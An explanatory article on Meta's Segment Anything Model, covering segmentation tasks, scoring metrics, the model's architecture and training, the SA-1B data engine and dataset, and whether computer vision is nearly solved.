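# The Segment Anything Model and the question of whether computer vision is nearly solved

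## What segmentation is, and what solving vision could mean

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) is a computer vision model that outlines objects in images. Meta released it on 5 April 2023 together with SA-1B, a dataset of 1.1 billion object outlines on 11 million photographs. A user clicks on an object or draws a box around it, and SAM returns the pixels that the object covers. According to Meta's announcement, *Introducing Segment Anything* (2023), this works for any object in any image, including underwater photographs and cell microscopy images, with no further training.

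Language processing had changed in a similar way a few years earlier, when single general models began to replace the separate programs that translated, summarised or sorted text. Jim Fan, a researcher at the chip maker Nvidia, spoke of a "GPT-3 moment" for vision, referring to the 2020 language model that made that shift obvious. So the release raised the broader question of whether computer vision, the part of AI that extracts information from images and video, is nearly solved.

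### The main tasks, on one street photograph

A photograph of a city street might show two cars at the kerb, the nearer one hiding part of the farther one, and three people waiting at a crossing. It might also show the road, a row of buildings, some trees and the sky around them.

Image classification identifies which kinds of object appear in a picture, such as cars or bicycles. Detection also locates each object by drawing a labeled rectangle around it, but a rectangle around someone with an outstretched arm also includes a good deal of the background. Segmentation excludes that background by working pixel by pixel to produce a mask, the set of pixels in an image that belong to one object or region. Later sections also discuss depth estimation, which estimates how far away the surface shown at each pixel is from the camera, and tracking, which follows the same object from frame to frame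 through a video.

Segmentation comes in several kinds, which differ in what they treat as a region. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a category. In a street photo with three people and two cars that touch in the image, it marks both cars as a single region, so the output doesn't show that there are two. Instance segmentation gives each countable object its own mask, so the same photo yields two car masks and three person masks, but none for the road or the sky.

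In *Panoptic Segmentation*, Kirillov, He and colleagues (2018) proposed a task that combines semantic and instance segmentation. It builds on the field's old distinction between countable "things", such as cars, and uncountable "stuff", such as grass, sky and road. Every pixel gets a category and an object number, so the pixels of two cars are labelled "car, 1" and "car, 2". The number has no meaning for sky, so all sky pixels form one region. Because each pixel has only one category and number, panoptic masks cannot overlap, whereas instance segmentation allows two masks to include the same pixel.

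In interactive segmentation, a person shows the program which object to segment. For example, the person clicks on the farther car, and the program proposes a mask. If the mask spills onto the nearer car, a second click marks the spill as background, and the program corrects the mask. The mask has no category label, because the program can separate the car from its surroundings without identifying it as a car.

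### How segmentation worked before 2023

For almost all of these jobs, researchers built specialist models, which handle one task or one kind of image. Kirillov and colleagues described a rift between the methods for stuff and the methods for things. Researchers used networks that classify all pixels at once for stuff, and detectors that typically propose candidate regions and then examine each one for things. The datasets and scores differed too.

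Some later networks handled semantic, instance and panoptic segmentation together. But as Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era*, these networks were still limited to a fixed set of tasks and a closed vocabulary, a list of categories that their makers choose before training. A model trained to label only cars, people and roads can't label an electric scooter as one, so it can overlook the scooter or mistake it for something on its list. An open-vocabulary model takes any category name as input.

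Adding "scooter" to a closed list meant collecting masks of scooters. Meta said this usually took thousands or even tens of thousands of segmented examples, along with the computing power and experts to train the model. Much of this work was done by hand. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) introduced the field's best-known dataset, COCO (Common Objects in Context), which holds 2.5 million labelled objects of 91 everyday types in 328,000 photographs. Researchers came to use an 80-category version of it as their standard test. Crowd workers needed more than 22 hours to draw 1,000 masks, or about 80 seconds for each. At that rate, the whole dataset took some 55,000 hours of outlining, on top of roughly 30,000 hours spent finding and naming the objects. Only about one worker in three passed the required training exercise.

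A four-year-old would recognise COCO's categories. In *LVIS*, Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019) set out to label the same photographs with more than 1,000 categories, many of which have few examples. They wanted to test models on the long tail, meaning the many categories that are each rare but together make up a large share of cases.

### Scoring a mask

The basic measure of a mask is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two masks divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose the visible part of the farther car covers 1,000 pixels, a model's mask covers 900, and 850 pixels lie in both. Together they cover 1,000 + 900 − 850 = 1,050 pixels, so the IoU is 850/1,050, or about 0.81. The model has missed 150 pixels of the car and included 50 pixels of something else, and both errors lower the score. A perfect match scores 1, and two masks that do not overlap score 0.

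The same error in pixels lowers IoU more for small objects than for large ones. Shifting a perfect mask of a square object one pixel to the side lowers the IoU to 0.98 if the object is 100 pixels wide, but to 0.82 if it is 10 pixels wide.

A model that searches a whole photograph can also miss objects or report objects that are not there. Researchers account for both errors with average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding all objects with few false alarms. The model gives each mask a confidence score, and the scorer checks the masks from most to least confident. Suppose a model returns three "car" masks for the street. The first fits the nearer car, the second is a patch of shadow, and the third fits the farther car. After the first mask, the model has found half of the cars, and precision is 100% because everything reported so far is correct. It finds the other car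 at the third mask, where precision is 67% because two of the three masks are correct. AP averages the precision at these two points, which gives about 83. If the model had ranked the shadow last, it would have scored 100, so AP also rewards a model for being less confident where it is wrong.

Whether a mask "fits" depends on how much overlap the scorer requires. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) explains that COCO's scorer repeats the calculation at ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and averages the results. The car mask with an IoU of 0.81 counts as a hit at seven thresholds and a miss at the other three. A model with an AP of 50 may therefore be finding nearly all of the objects and drawing them loosely, rather than missing half of them.

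The scorer then averages over categories. This has a large effect on LVIS, where a category with a handful of examples counts as much as "person". Nobody could check every photograph for 1,000 categories, so Gupta and colleagues score each category only on the photographs that annotators have checked for it. They also criticised COCO's hand-drawn masks as relatively coarse. Beyond a certain point, a better outline no longer scores higher on COCO, because the reference outline is imprecise.

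### What vision borrowed from language models

The terms researchers use to discuss SAM come from work on text. OpenAI trained GPT-3, published in 2020, only to predict the next piece of text in an enormous amount of writing from the web. The model could then do tasks nobody had specifically trained it to do. A user can type "Translate into French: the red car", and the most likely continuation is the French translation. This kind of input, which specifies the task, is called a prompt. The user can also put a few worked examples in the prompt and leave the last one unfinished. The model picks up the pattern without any change to its weights, the internal numbers adjusted during training. Researchers call this in-context learning.

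A foundation model learns from broad data at scale and can then be adapted or prompted for many tasks. Zero-shot transfer means that a model performs a task, or handles a dataset, without having trained on it. In vision, this is often a weaker claim than it sounds. If a model has trained on millions of street photographs, a test on a different collection of street photographs still counts as zero-shot. A zero-shot result is more informative when the test images are less similar to the training images.

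The transformer is the type of neural network behind GPT-3, and *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) builds SAM on a version of it for images. A transformer cuts its input into pieces, such as fragments of words in a text or small square patches in a picture, and turns each piece into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates every list with information from the others, giving more weight to the relevant ones. A patch of grey metal can end up with different numbers depending on whether wheels or kitchen cupboards surround it. The final lists make up the image embedding, a numerical summary of what is where in the picture. Producing the embedding takes most of the computation, but a program can store it and reuse it for every further question about the same image.

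### Four senses of "solved"

People who disagree about whether vision is solved are often applying different tests. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Training the AIs' Eyes*, a podcast episode from April 2026, the host Nathan Labenz offered a working definition: vision is solved if no vision problem remains that people could not crack by really putting their minds to it. His guest Joseph Nelson, the head of the vision-software company Roboflow, set the bar elsewhere. For him a problem is solved when he can simply ask a model and it already understands. Imagine a specialist model that engineers spend six months building for one factory line. On Labenz's definition it is a success. On Nelson's, the fact that anyone had to build it suggests that the problem is still open. (Roboflow sells tools for building such models, which gives Nelson a commercial interest in the second view.)

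Four senses cover most of what people mean:

- (a) Saturation: the best systems score so close to the maximum on the standard benchmarks that the benchmarks no longer separate them.
- (b) Generality: one model does every visual task without retraining.
- (c) Reliability: the system is right on nearly all inputs, rare ones included.
- (d) Sufficiency for action: what the system gets from images is enough for acting in the world.

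A system can have any one of these properties and lack another. Saturation without reliability is the easiest combination to find. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models 544 elementary questions, some in text and some with images. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, which leaves little room for improvement. When a model had to be right every time, over repeated runs and close variants of a question, the same five averaged 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the models. The questions lean difficult, since each family of variants was based on a question that at least one model had got wrong. But occasional errors can produce such a gap on their own. A system that is right 97% of the time gets four independent judgements in a row right about 89% of the time, and fifty in a row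 about 22% of the time.

Solving vision could mean achieving generality. In the white paper *Visual General Intelligence* (Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues, 2026), Robert Geirhos of Google DeepMind describes visual intelligence as the ability to solve any visual task without explicit training on each new one. Mintun and colleagues had aimed lower, at a model that could adapt to many segmentation tasks, "though not all". Geirhos's description leaves open how well a model must do a task to count as solving it. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), which tests the sorting of discarded data-centre hardware by sight, illustrates the problem. SAM 3, a successor of SAM that accepts names as prompts, was tested without extra training. It found the object in 95.9% of the images but named it correctly in only 33.1%, so a recycling plant could not have used its label about two times out of three.

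How reliable vision models seem depends largely on which images they are tested on. Nelson listed counting the people in an image among the problems that are more or less solved. Seven months later, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported in *HumanSightBench* that the best of eight models solved 27.5% of their counting questions, even with three tries at each. The two statements are compatible because Nelson was describing everyday scenes, while Su and colleagues kept only questions that three people had all answered correctly, then removed those that the models had already mastered. Their result shows that models fail on many images in which people count easily, but it does not estimate how often models miscount in ordinary photographs.

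A reliable vision system is not necessarily sufficient for action, because it may be too slow. Nelson mentions waits of 40 seconds for an answer from a large model. On a production line, a correct answer after 40 seconds is useless because the faulty part has already gone by.

Yilun Du of Harvard, another contributor to the white paper by Kataoka and colleagues, argues that visual intelligence has to enable a robot to perceive, reason and act reliably in the physical world. That takes more than recognition. The start-up Elorian showed three leading models a long shelf of law journals and asked whether two more white books would fit. The existing gaps had room for them, but according to Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), all three models answered on each of three attempts that there was too little space. Elorian picked the example for display, so it is weak evidence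 of how common such mistakes are. But a robot that shelves books would need to judge whether they fit, and a perfect mask of every volume would not be enough for that.

Conversely, a machine can act well without seeing anything. Deva Ramanan of Carnegie Mellon University notes in the same white paper that the vast majority of legged-robot demonstrations run "blind", meaning that the robot uses no camera and relies on sensors that measure the position of its joints. A video of a robot doing a backflip is therefore poor evidence of how well machines can see.

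Not everyone accepts action as the measure of whether vision is solved. David Fouhey of New York University, writing alongside Du and Ramanan, works on models that reveal the Sun's magnetic field in new detail. No robot will ever act on that scene, and his colleagues in solar physics want to know whether the images contain systematic errors and whether anyone can catch them.

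## Promptable segmentation: the task and how the model performs it

GPT-3 could do many tasks after training on only one. Mintun and colleagues looked for a single training task that would make a segmentation model similarly flexible. They settled on promptable segmentation, in which the model must return a valid mask for any prompt.

A prompt can be anything that indicates what to segment, such as a point on the object, a point on the background, a rough box or mask, or a phrase. A mask is valid if it is a reasonable mask for at least one object that the prompt could refer to. If someone clicks on a man's shirt, a mask of the shirt or of the whole man is valid, but a mask of the shirt plus his neighbour's arm is not.

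An interactive segmentation program only has to reach the right mask after enough clicks, so a poor first attempt does little harm. A promptable model has to return a usable mask for every prompt, because the prompt may come from another program that will not correct the result. For example, a detector can find the cats in a photo and pass their bounding boxes to SAM, which returns a mask for each cat. Meta also imagined headsets that would prompt SAM with the point the wearer is looking at.

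The earlier networks that combined semantic, instance and panoptic segmentation could do only those tasks, but SAM can contribute to tasks it wasn't designed for as a component of a larger system. This generality is weaker than GPT-3's, because the rest of the system has to supply whatever SAM lacks. In the cat example, the detector supplies all the information about cats.

### From photograph to mask

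SAM consists of two encoders, one for the image and one for the prompt, and a decoder that produces the masks.

The image encoder is a large vision transformer with about 636 million weights. Meta started with a network that had learned to fill in hidden patches of pictures, then trained it on masks. SAM resizes each photograph so that its longer side is 1,024 pixels, pads the shorter side to make a square, and cuts the square into a 64-by-64 grid of patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. The encoder's output, called the image embedding, has 256 numbers for each position in the grid.

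The prompt encoder turns a point into a list of 256 numbers, the sum of a code for its location and a code that marks it as object or background. A box becomes two such lists, one each for its top-left and bottom-right corners. A rough mask is laid out like the picture, so SAM shrinks it to the 64-by-64 grid and adds it to the image embedding position by position. Only an experimental version of SAM accepts text. For that version, Mintun and colleagues used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns phrases and images into comparable lists of numbers.

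The mask decoder combines the prompt with the image. It also receives a few output tokens, which are lists of numbers that start out the same for every picture and end up describing the masks. As Mintun and colleagues explain in their supplementary material, the decoder has two blocks, and each block performs four steps:

1. The prompt lists and the output tokens exchange information, so that the decoder can take a click on the shirt together with a second click on the background.
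2. They draw information from the image embedding about what is in the picture, at the click and elsewhere.
3. A small network updates each list separately.
4. The image embedding draws information from the lists in turn. After a click on the shirt, the numbers for the patches of shirt change differently from those for the patches of sky.

Attention therefore runs from the prompt to the image and back. The decoder adds the location codes again at every attention step to preserve the position of the click.

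The decoder then enlarges the grid to 256 by 256 positions with 32 numbers each, and a small network turns each output token into 32 numbers. To decide whether a position belongs to the object, SAM multiplies the token's numbers by the position's numbers, pair by pair, and adds up the products. A positive total means object and a negative one means background. With two numbers instead of 32, a token of (2, −1) and a shirt position of (1.5, 0.5) give 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the position is part of the mask. A sky position of (0.2, 1) gives 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so it is background. In effect, the decoder builds a new classifier for every prompt, specific to one object in one picture.

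SAM uses another output token to estimate each mask's IoU with the object it covers, since a new photograph has no reference mask from which to calculate it. When SAM returns several masks, it ranks them by this estimate of their quality.

A program can reuse an image's stored embedding because the image encoder doesn't use the prompt. The decoder needs less than 1% of the encoder's computation, so each new prompt takes about 50 milliseconds in a web browser on an ordinary processor, and twenty clicks on the same photograph add about a second. Meta needed this speed because the people who labelled its training images worked in a browser and had to see the effect of each click at once. Reusing the embedding doesn't help when every image is new, as in live video. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that SAM as a whole does not run in real time with its large encoder.

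### Why one click returns three masks

A click on a shirt could mean the shirt or the person wearing it. Suppose the training data contain many such clicks, and the reference mask is the shirt in half of the cases and the whole person in the other half. Pixels on the shirt are always in the reference mask, but pixels on the face, trousers and hands are in it only half of the time, and the click doesn't indicate which half. A model that can return only one mask minimizes its average error by giving those uncertain pixels a probability of 0.5. Since the final mask includes only pixels above 0.5, small fluctuations decide which parts of the person it contains. The result can be a mask of the shirt and half of the face, which is valid for neither the shirt nor the person.

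SAM avoids this by predicting three masks for a single click. During training, the software computes the loss of each one, a number that measures how far the mask is from the reference. It then adjusts the model using only the lowest of the three. Suppose that the reference is the whole person, and that the three masks and their losses are as follows:

| Predicted mask | Loss | Used for training? |
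|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 0.9 | No |
| Person | 0.2 | Yes |
| Shirt pocket | 1.3 | No |

The model gets better at outlining the person, and training doesn't penalize the shirt mask for outlining something else. When the reference in a later example is the shirt, the shirt mask has the lowest loss, so it improves. Training on the average of the three losses (0.8 here) would pull all three masks towards the person in one example and towards the shirt in the next, and all three would become the same blurry mask.

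Mintun and colleagues chose three outputs because nested objects are often at most three deep: a whole, a part and a subpart. To check that the extra outputs help, they had people rate masks from 1 to 10. The three-output model scored higher than a single-output version on all seven datasets, such as 8.1 to 7.7 on LVIS photographs. The raters accepted any valid object, so the gain cannot come from guessing more often which object the dataset had labeled.

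When SAM receives more than one prompt, ambiguity is much rarer and the three masks would be nearly identical. SAM then returns a single mask from a fourth output, which it never uses for a single click.

Three masks do not cover every case. In an example from *Segment Anything Model for Medical Image Analysis* (2023), a click on the dead tissue inside a brain tumour could mean five things: that tissue, the tumour, one hemisphere, the brain or the head. In *Semantic-SAM* (2023), Li, Zhang and colleagues say that most images in SA-1B have up to six levels of masks per click. They also object to the lowest-loss rule because it matches SAM's three masks to one reference mask at a time and never trains them to cover all the levels together.

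Their own model returns six masks and learns to match them to all the reference masks at a click. Averaged over every level, its IoU was 0.890, against 0.835 for the largest SAM, even though SAM had trained on the test images. Part of the gap comes from having more masks. When Li and colleagues gave SAM two clicks so that it produced six, it reached 0.865. They also retrained a smaller version of their model with a training rule like SAM's, and its score fell from 0.881 to 0.732. This drop is better evidence that the rule matters, though its size may be particular to their model, since SAM scores well above 0.732 with that rule.

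Even when the right mask is among the three, SAM may not rank it first. Li and colleagues tested a mid-sized SAM on COCO with one click per object. The average IoU was 0.557 for the mask SAM ranked highest and 0.705 for whichever of the three fitted best. Much of the error therefore came from ranking the wrong mask first. A person can pick another mask or click again, but a program that uses the top-ranked mask needs some other way to tell which mask is wanted.

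Sometimes the user wants none of the three masks. *Task-Specific Adaptation of Segmentation Foundation Model via Prompt Learning* (2024) describes a user who needs only the skin of a face, while SAM's mask of the whole face includes the hair. That mask is valid, so SAM has done its task correctly, but the user can't use it.

### Losses and simulated clicks

The loss for a mask combines two formulas. The focal loss looks at each pixel separately. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for a pixel, the pixel's loss in the usual version is

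focal loss = −(1 − p)² log p

Without the factor (1 − p)², this would be the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. The factor shrinks the losses of easy pixels, which are so numerous that their small losses could otherwise add up and outweigh those of the few hard ones. A pixel in the middle of the shirt with p = 0.9 has a loss of about 0.001, and a pixel at the collar with p = 0.3 has a loss of about 0.59, so the hard pixel counts about 560 times as much as the easy one. Without the factor, it would count only about 11 times as much.

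The dice loss looks at the mask as a whole:

dice loss = 1 − 2 Σ qᵢgᵢ / (Σ qᵢ + Σ gᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the predicted probability that pixel i belongs to the object, and gᵢ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. If a car covers 1,000 pixels and the predicted mask covers 900, 850 of which are on the car, the dice loss is 1 − 1,700/1,900, or about 0.11. This formula corrects for the size of the object. If a model completely misses an object of 100 pixels in an image of a million, it still gets 99.99% of the pixels right, but its dice loss is 1, the worst possible.

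Mintun and colleagues weight the focal loss by 20 and the dice loss by 1, then add them. They also add the squared error of the predicted IoU, so that the model learns to estimate the quality of its own masks. If it predicts an IoU of 0.9 for a mask that scores 0.7, the error adds 0.04 to the loss.

For each reference mask, the training software imitates a user who keeps correcting the model. It first gives the model either a random point on the object or a box around it, with equal probability. It shifts the box's edges slightly at random because some users will draw boxes loosely. The software then takes the returned mask that SAM ranks highest and places a new point where that mask differs from the reference. It labels the point as object if the mask missed that spot, such as a car's bumper, or as background if the mask wrongly included it, such as the road beside the car. The model then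 uses this point and its previous mask to produce new masks.

The software adds eight correction points in this way. In two further rounds, one at a random stage and one at the end, the model gets no new point and can only refine its last mask. With the initial prompt, that makes 11 rounds per mask. Mintun and colleagues tried up to 16 correction points but saw little benefit beyond eight. Earlier interactive methods used one or a few rounds for each update of the model. SAM can use 11 because each round reuses the image embedding and runs only the decoder, which needs little compute. The full training took 68 hours on 256 graphics processors.

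This procedure compares each mask with one reference but never checks whether the mask is valid. After a single click, it ignores two of the three outputs. Those two are usually sensible only because other examples have trained them on other readings of a click. The method therefore needs many reference masks at every level, from pockets to people, which SA-1B provides. GPT-3 needed no such labels because it learned by predicting the next piece of existing text. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge this difference. SAM's encoder was first trained on unlabelled pictures, but they attribute the vast majority of SAM's abilities to training on masks.

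### What SAM leaves out

SAM doesn't name the objects it outlines. The documentation on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, describes SAM's output as a binary mask, which marks each pixel as belonging to the object or not. The masks in SA-1B have no category labels, so SAM had no names to learn from. *Vision and Language Reference Prompt into SAM for Few-shot Segmentation* (2025) says SAM's practical use is limited because it doesn't name objects and because someone must supply a prompt for every image.

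Mintun and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to design simple prompts for semantic and panoptic segmentation. A click marks one place, but semantic segmentation needs a category for every pixel. Prompting SAM with a regular grid of points could produce masks for nearly everything in a street scene. But the masks for the wheel, the door and the car would overlap, which panoptic segmentation does not allow. Another program would have to choose between parts and whole objects and supply the categories.

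According to Mintun and colleagues, SAM can miss fine structures, sometimes adds small stray patches, and draws less crisp boundaries than slower methods that zoom in on the object. The decoder's grid probably contributes to this, since each of its positions covers 4 by 4 pixels of the resized photograph. The researchers expected dedicated interactive programs to do better when a user gives many clicks, and specialist tools to do better in their own fields. They also called segmentation a "fractional" subset of computer vision, so even a perfect SAM would be far from a single model for every visual task.

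### Objects without names

SAM has no names for anything, so it is not obvious what Meta could mean when it said, on releasing the model, that SAM had learned "a general notion of what objects are". Jim Fan made much the same claim in a post that appears in The Decoder's *Metas "Segment Anything" is the GPT-3 moment for computer vision*.

Researchers have looked for an answer in SAM's image embeddings. *Bridge the Points* (2024) shows examples in which the embeddings are nearly identical across one object and clearly different for the object next to it. They were much less useful for finding an object of the same kind in another photograph, a task at which DINOv2, another image encoder, did better. *SAM-CP* (2024) likewise reports that different categories overlap in SAM's features.

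SAM still represents some information about categories. Mintun and colleagues found that masks with similar embeddings in the same image often showed similar kinds of object, although they called this result preliminary. *SANSA* (2025) found that a single layer added to SAM's successor, SAM 2, could learn to distinguish categories using the model's unchanged features. So these models represent the boundaries between things much more clearly than their similarities.

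SAM learned what counts as one object from people. Meta told its annotators to outline every object they could identify but left many choices to them, so one annotator might give a pair of boots a single mask while another might mask each boot separately. Mintun and colleagues also suggested that annotators label things they could name or describe, but did not record the names. Later, they told the people who rated SAM's masks to consider, in doubtful cases, whether they could name the object, though they allowed exceptions such as an unusual machine component. Names thus influenced what SAM learned to outline, even though the model never received any. SAM's masks are best understood as predictions of where people would draw outlines, and people's conventions are not always consistent.

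Whether three people in a crowd count as an object depends on the prompt. The rating guidelines by Mintun and colleagues accept a mask of a whole crowd or of one person in it. But by their rule for piles of apples, a mask of three people would be an error if the user had clicked on one of them, and correct if the user had drawn a box around all three.

A pile of sand would presumably count too, either as a collection or as "stuff", but an arbitrary half of it would not. If the pile lies on a beach, though, the guidelines don't specify where the pile ends, so two careful annotators could reasonably draw different outlines.

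Holes complicate segmentation because they have an outline but no material of their own. A click in the middle of a doughnut lands on the table behind it, so the table is a valid answer, but the user may have meant the hole or the doughnut. Datasets also treat holes differently. LVIS masks are simple polygons that cannot contain holes, so the reference mask for a doughnut would include the table visible through the middle. For SA-1B, Meta kept larger holes but filled any smaller than 100 pixels, because an estimated 4% of the automatic masks had small holes that should not have been there.

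A car reflected in a shop window has a clear outline and a name, so it would satisfy the rule of thumb. SAM's masks can overlap, so the window and the reflected car can each have one. But there is no car behind the glass, and someone who needs to know what is physically on the street would not want the reflection counted.

Defining an object instead as a unit that moves as a whole excludes reflections. The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others have shown that infants divide what they see into such units. *Discovering and using Spelke segments* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a segmentation method. Its model, SpelkeNet, is trained on internet videos to predict how the parts of a scene will move. Given a still image, the method applies a virtual "poke" to one point, and the model predicts what else would move. The method repeats this with pokes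 in different directions, and the pixels that consistently move along with the poke form the object. It needs neither outlines drawn by people nor names for objects. *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (2023), which describes an earlier version, explicitly includes unfamiliar objects that have no name but move as one.

By this definition, a crowd is many objects, and a loose pile of sand is not one object, since a push moves only some of it. Venkatesh and colleagues point out that SAM often outlines things that do not move on their own, such as shadows, logos on bottles and parts of camera lenses. SpelkeNet outperformed SAM on their test set of 500 images, but they had removed sky, ground and fixtures such as kitchen sinks from that set, which SAM's makers wanted it to outline. The result therefore reflects a difference in how objects are defined at least as much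 as a failure of SAM.

The better definition depends on the job. A designer who wants to recolour the logo on a bottle needs a mask of the logo. Venkatesh and colleagues describe a household robot clearing a table. The robot has to work out that a plate and the food on it will move together, but that a napkin on the plate can be picked up separately. SAM can outline all three, but its masks do not indicate which will move together.

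## The data engine, the SA-1B dataset and the work built on them

The web did not contain the reference masks needed to train SAM. OpenAI could train GPT-3 and CLIP on online text and image captions that people had written for other purposes. But someone who captions a holiday photo "my sister on the beach" has no reason to trace the sister's outline pixel by pixel, so almost no masks exist unless someone has paid for them.

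Segmentation masks are slow to make by hand. Fine labelling of a single street photograph for Cityscapes, a driving dataset, took 90 minutes, according to *Can Unsupervised Segmentation Reduce Annotation Costs for Video Semantic Segmentation?* (2026). At COCO's rate of about 80 seconds per mask, the 1.1 billion masks in SA-1B would have taken 12,000 people a year of full-time work. Mintun and colleagues avoided this with a data engine, a loop in which a model helps people label images and then trains on those labels.

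### Three stages, with less human work in each

In the assisted-manual stage, professional annotators worked in a browser tool that ran an early version of SAM trained on public datasets. They clicked on an object, corrected the mask with further clicks, and could finish it with a pixel-precise brush and eraser. They started with the most prominent object in each picture, and the researchers encouraged them to go on to the next picture once a mask took more than 30 seconds. Once there were enough new masks, the researchers retrained SAM on those alone. They did this six times and moved to larger image encoders as they went.

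Over this stage, the average time per mask fell from 34 to 14 seconds, and the average number of masks per image rose from 20 to 44. Mintun and colleagues credit the improving model for the speed. But the annotators also received regular feedback, which the researchers say greatly improved their speed and quality, so some of the gain probably came from practice. The stage produced 4.3 million masks on 120,000 images.

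The semi-automatic stage was meant to capture less conspicuous objects. The researchers trained a detector to find objects of any kind and used it to fill in the masks that the software could produce with confidence. Annotators saw each image with these masks in place and added the missing ones. The remaining objects were harder, so the time per mask went back up to 34 seconds. This stage added 5.9 million masks on 180,000 images and raised the average to 72 masks per image, including the automatic ones.

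The project employed 130 annotators, all in Kenya. If people made all 10.2 million masks from these two stages at the reported speeds, they spent between 70,000 and 95,000 hours on them. COCO's workers had spent about 85,000 hours on 2.5 million masks, including the time for finding and naming objects. About the same human effort thus produced four times as many masks, as well as a model that could make more without people.

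In the fully automatic stage, a program laid a grid of 32 by 32 points over each picture and prompted SAM with every point. To catch small objects, it did the same with coarser grids on 20 overlapping close-ups of the picture. That makes 3,072 points and, at three masks per point, more than 9,000 candidate masks for one photograph. About 100 of them survived the following filters:

- Confidence: the program dropped any mask whose IoU SAM itself estimated at less than 0.88.
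- Stability: the program drew each mask with probability cut-offs of about 0.27 and 0.73 instead of the usual 0.5, and kept it only if these two versions had an IoU of at least 0.95.
- Size: masks that covered 95% or more of the picture went out.
- Duplicates: neighbouring points on a car return nearly the same mask. When the boxes around two masks overlapped with an IoU above 0.7, only one of the masks stayed, usually the one with the higher estimated quality.

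A white plate on a dark table would easily pass the stability filter, because the probabilities jump from nearly 0 to nearly 1 at the rim. Smoke fades out gradually, so the looser mask would be much larger than the stricter one, and the program would discard both. The filter removes bad masks, but it probably also leaves SA-1B with fewer masks of things with soft edges.

Mintun and colleagues ran this procedure on all 11 million images and got 1.1 billion masks, 99.1% of all those the data engine produced. SA-1B contains only these automatic masks, and Meta did not release the ones that people had made. Meta also trained the released SAM on the automatic masks alone. Its average IoU on 23 test datasets was only about 0.005 lower than that of a version trained on the masks from all three stages.

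### What the photographs show

Meta licensed the photographs from a company that works directly with photographers. The originals average 3,300 by 4,950 pixels, but Meta published smaller copies with faces and number plates blurred. SA-1B has 11 times as many images and 400 times as many masks as Open Images, the next largest segmentation dataset.

The photographs carry no location data. Mintun and colleagues inferred each photograph's country from its caption, so Georgia in the Caucasus can be confused with the US state. They found locations for only about a fifth of the images in the two older datasets. The shares below are therefore estimates.

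| Where the photographs come from | SA-1B | COCO | Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 49.8% | 34.2% | 36.2% |
| Asia and Oceania | 36.2% | 11.4% | 14.3% |
| North America | 7.7% | 48.3% | 42.8% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3.5% | 3.1% | 5.0% |
| Africa | 2.8% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| High-income countries | 54.0% | 89.1% | 87.5% |
| Middle-income countries | 45.0% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

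The biggest change is the large share of images from middle-income countries, offset mostly by a smaller share from North America. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but supplies a slightly smaller share of the images than it does in COCO. Its 28 million masks are still about ten times the total in any earlier dataset. Images from poorer countries have about as many masks each as those from richer ones.

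Mintun and colleagues compared SAM's accuracy across groups of people. They found no clear differences by perceived gender or skin tone when SAM outlined people, but when it outlined clothing, it was more accurate for people who looked masculine than for people who looked feminine. The average IoU was 0.81 against 0.76 after one click, and 0.92 against 0.91 after three.

### A quality check that starts from the model's answer

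SAM generated all the masks in SA-1B, so the dataset's value depends on their quality. Mintun and colleagues picked 500 images at random, with about 50,000 masks, and asked their professional annotators to improve every mask. The IoU between the original and corrected masks was above 0.90 in 94% of cases and above 0.75 in 97%. For comparison, they cite estimates that two people who outline the same object agree with an IoU of 0.85 to 0.91.

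That comparison favors the model. Two careful people who outline an object separately will differ all along its border, but an annotator who finds a finished mask acceptable leaves it unchanged, which gives an IoU of exactly 1. The annotators also made their corrections with SAM as well as with the brush and eraser, so a corrected mask may share SAM's tendencies. The researchers had also used the same kind of annotator review to choose the filter thresholds. The 94% is best read as the share of masks in which a professional saw little to fix. A stronger test would have had annotators outline the same objects without seeing SAM's masks.

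The check also could not reveal objects that SAM had missed, since it covered only existing masks. *Segment Anything without Supervision* (2024), from UC Berkeley, found such gaps using a method that needs no human labels. The method picked out human ears, animal tails and the digits on a small camera screen, which SA-1B had not reliably covered.

### More images, larger encoders

Mintun and colleagues tested how the amount of training data affected SAM by training versions on 100,000, 1 million and all 11 million images. They compared the versions' average IoU on the 23 test datasets after one click per object. Training on 1 million images gave about the same score as training on 11 million, but the score dropped sharply with 100,000. They also tried three sizes of image encoder. The largest clearly beat the smallest but barely beat the middle one, and they concluded that enlarging it further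 did "not appear fruitful at this time".

This differs from language models, which had kept improving with more data and more weights. The test may partly explain the difference. A single click on a shirt doesn't show whether the people who labelled the test image meant the shirt or its wearer, and more training data can't settle that. The researchers also scored whichever of SAM's three masks fitted best, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

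The labels are another likely cause. An earlier version of SAM made every mask in SA-1B, so using ten times as many images mostly added examples of what that version could already do. The images also came from a single supplier, so a random tenth of them has much the same mix of subjects as the whole.

The tests give good reason to think that adding more automatic masks on similar photographs would do little for promptable segmentation. They are weak evidence about whether scaling can lead to general vision, because the kind of image, the kind of label and the task stayed the same. They do undermine a simple analogy with GPT-3, in which a vision lab could repeat the SA-1B process at ten times the size and expect new abilities to appear. The result was good news for small research groups, since a tenth of the dataset was enough.

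### Do the labels have to come from people?

Mintun and colleagues argued that ordinary training on labelled examples works well where a data engine can multiply the available labels. Many researchers had instead expected foundation models for vision to learn from raw data without labels, as GPT-3 had, and the Berkeley project tested that approach.

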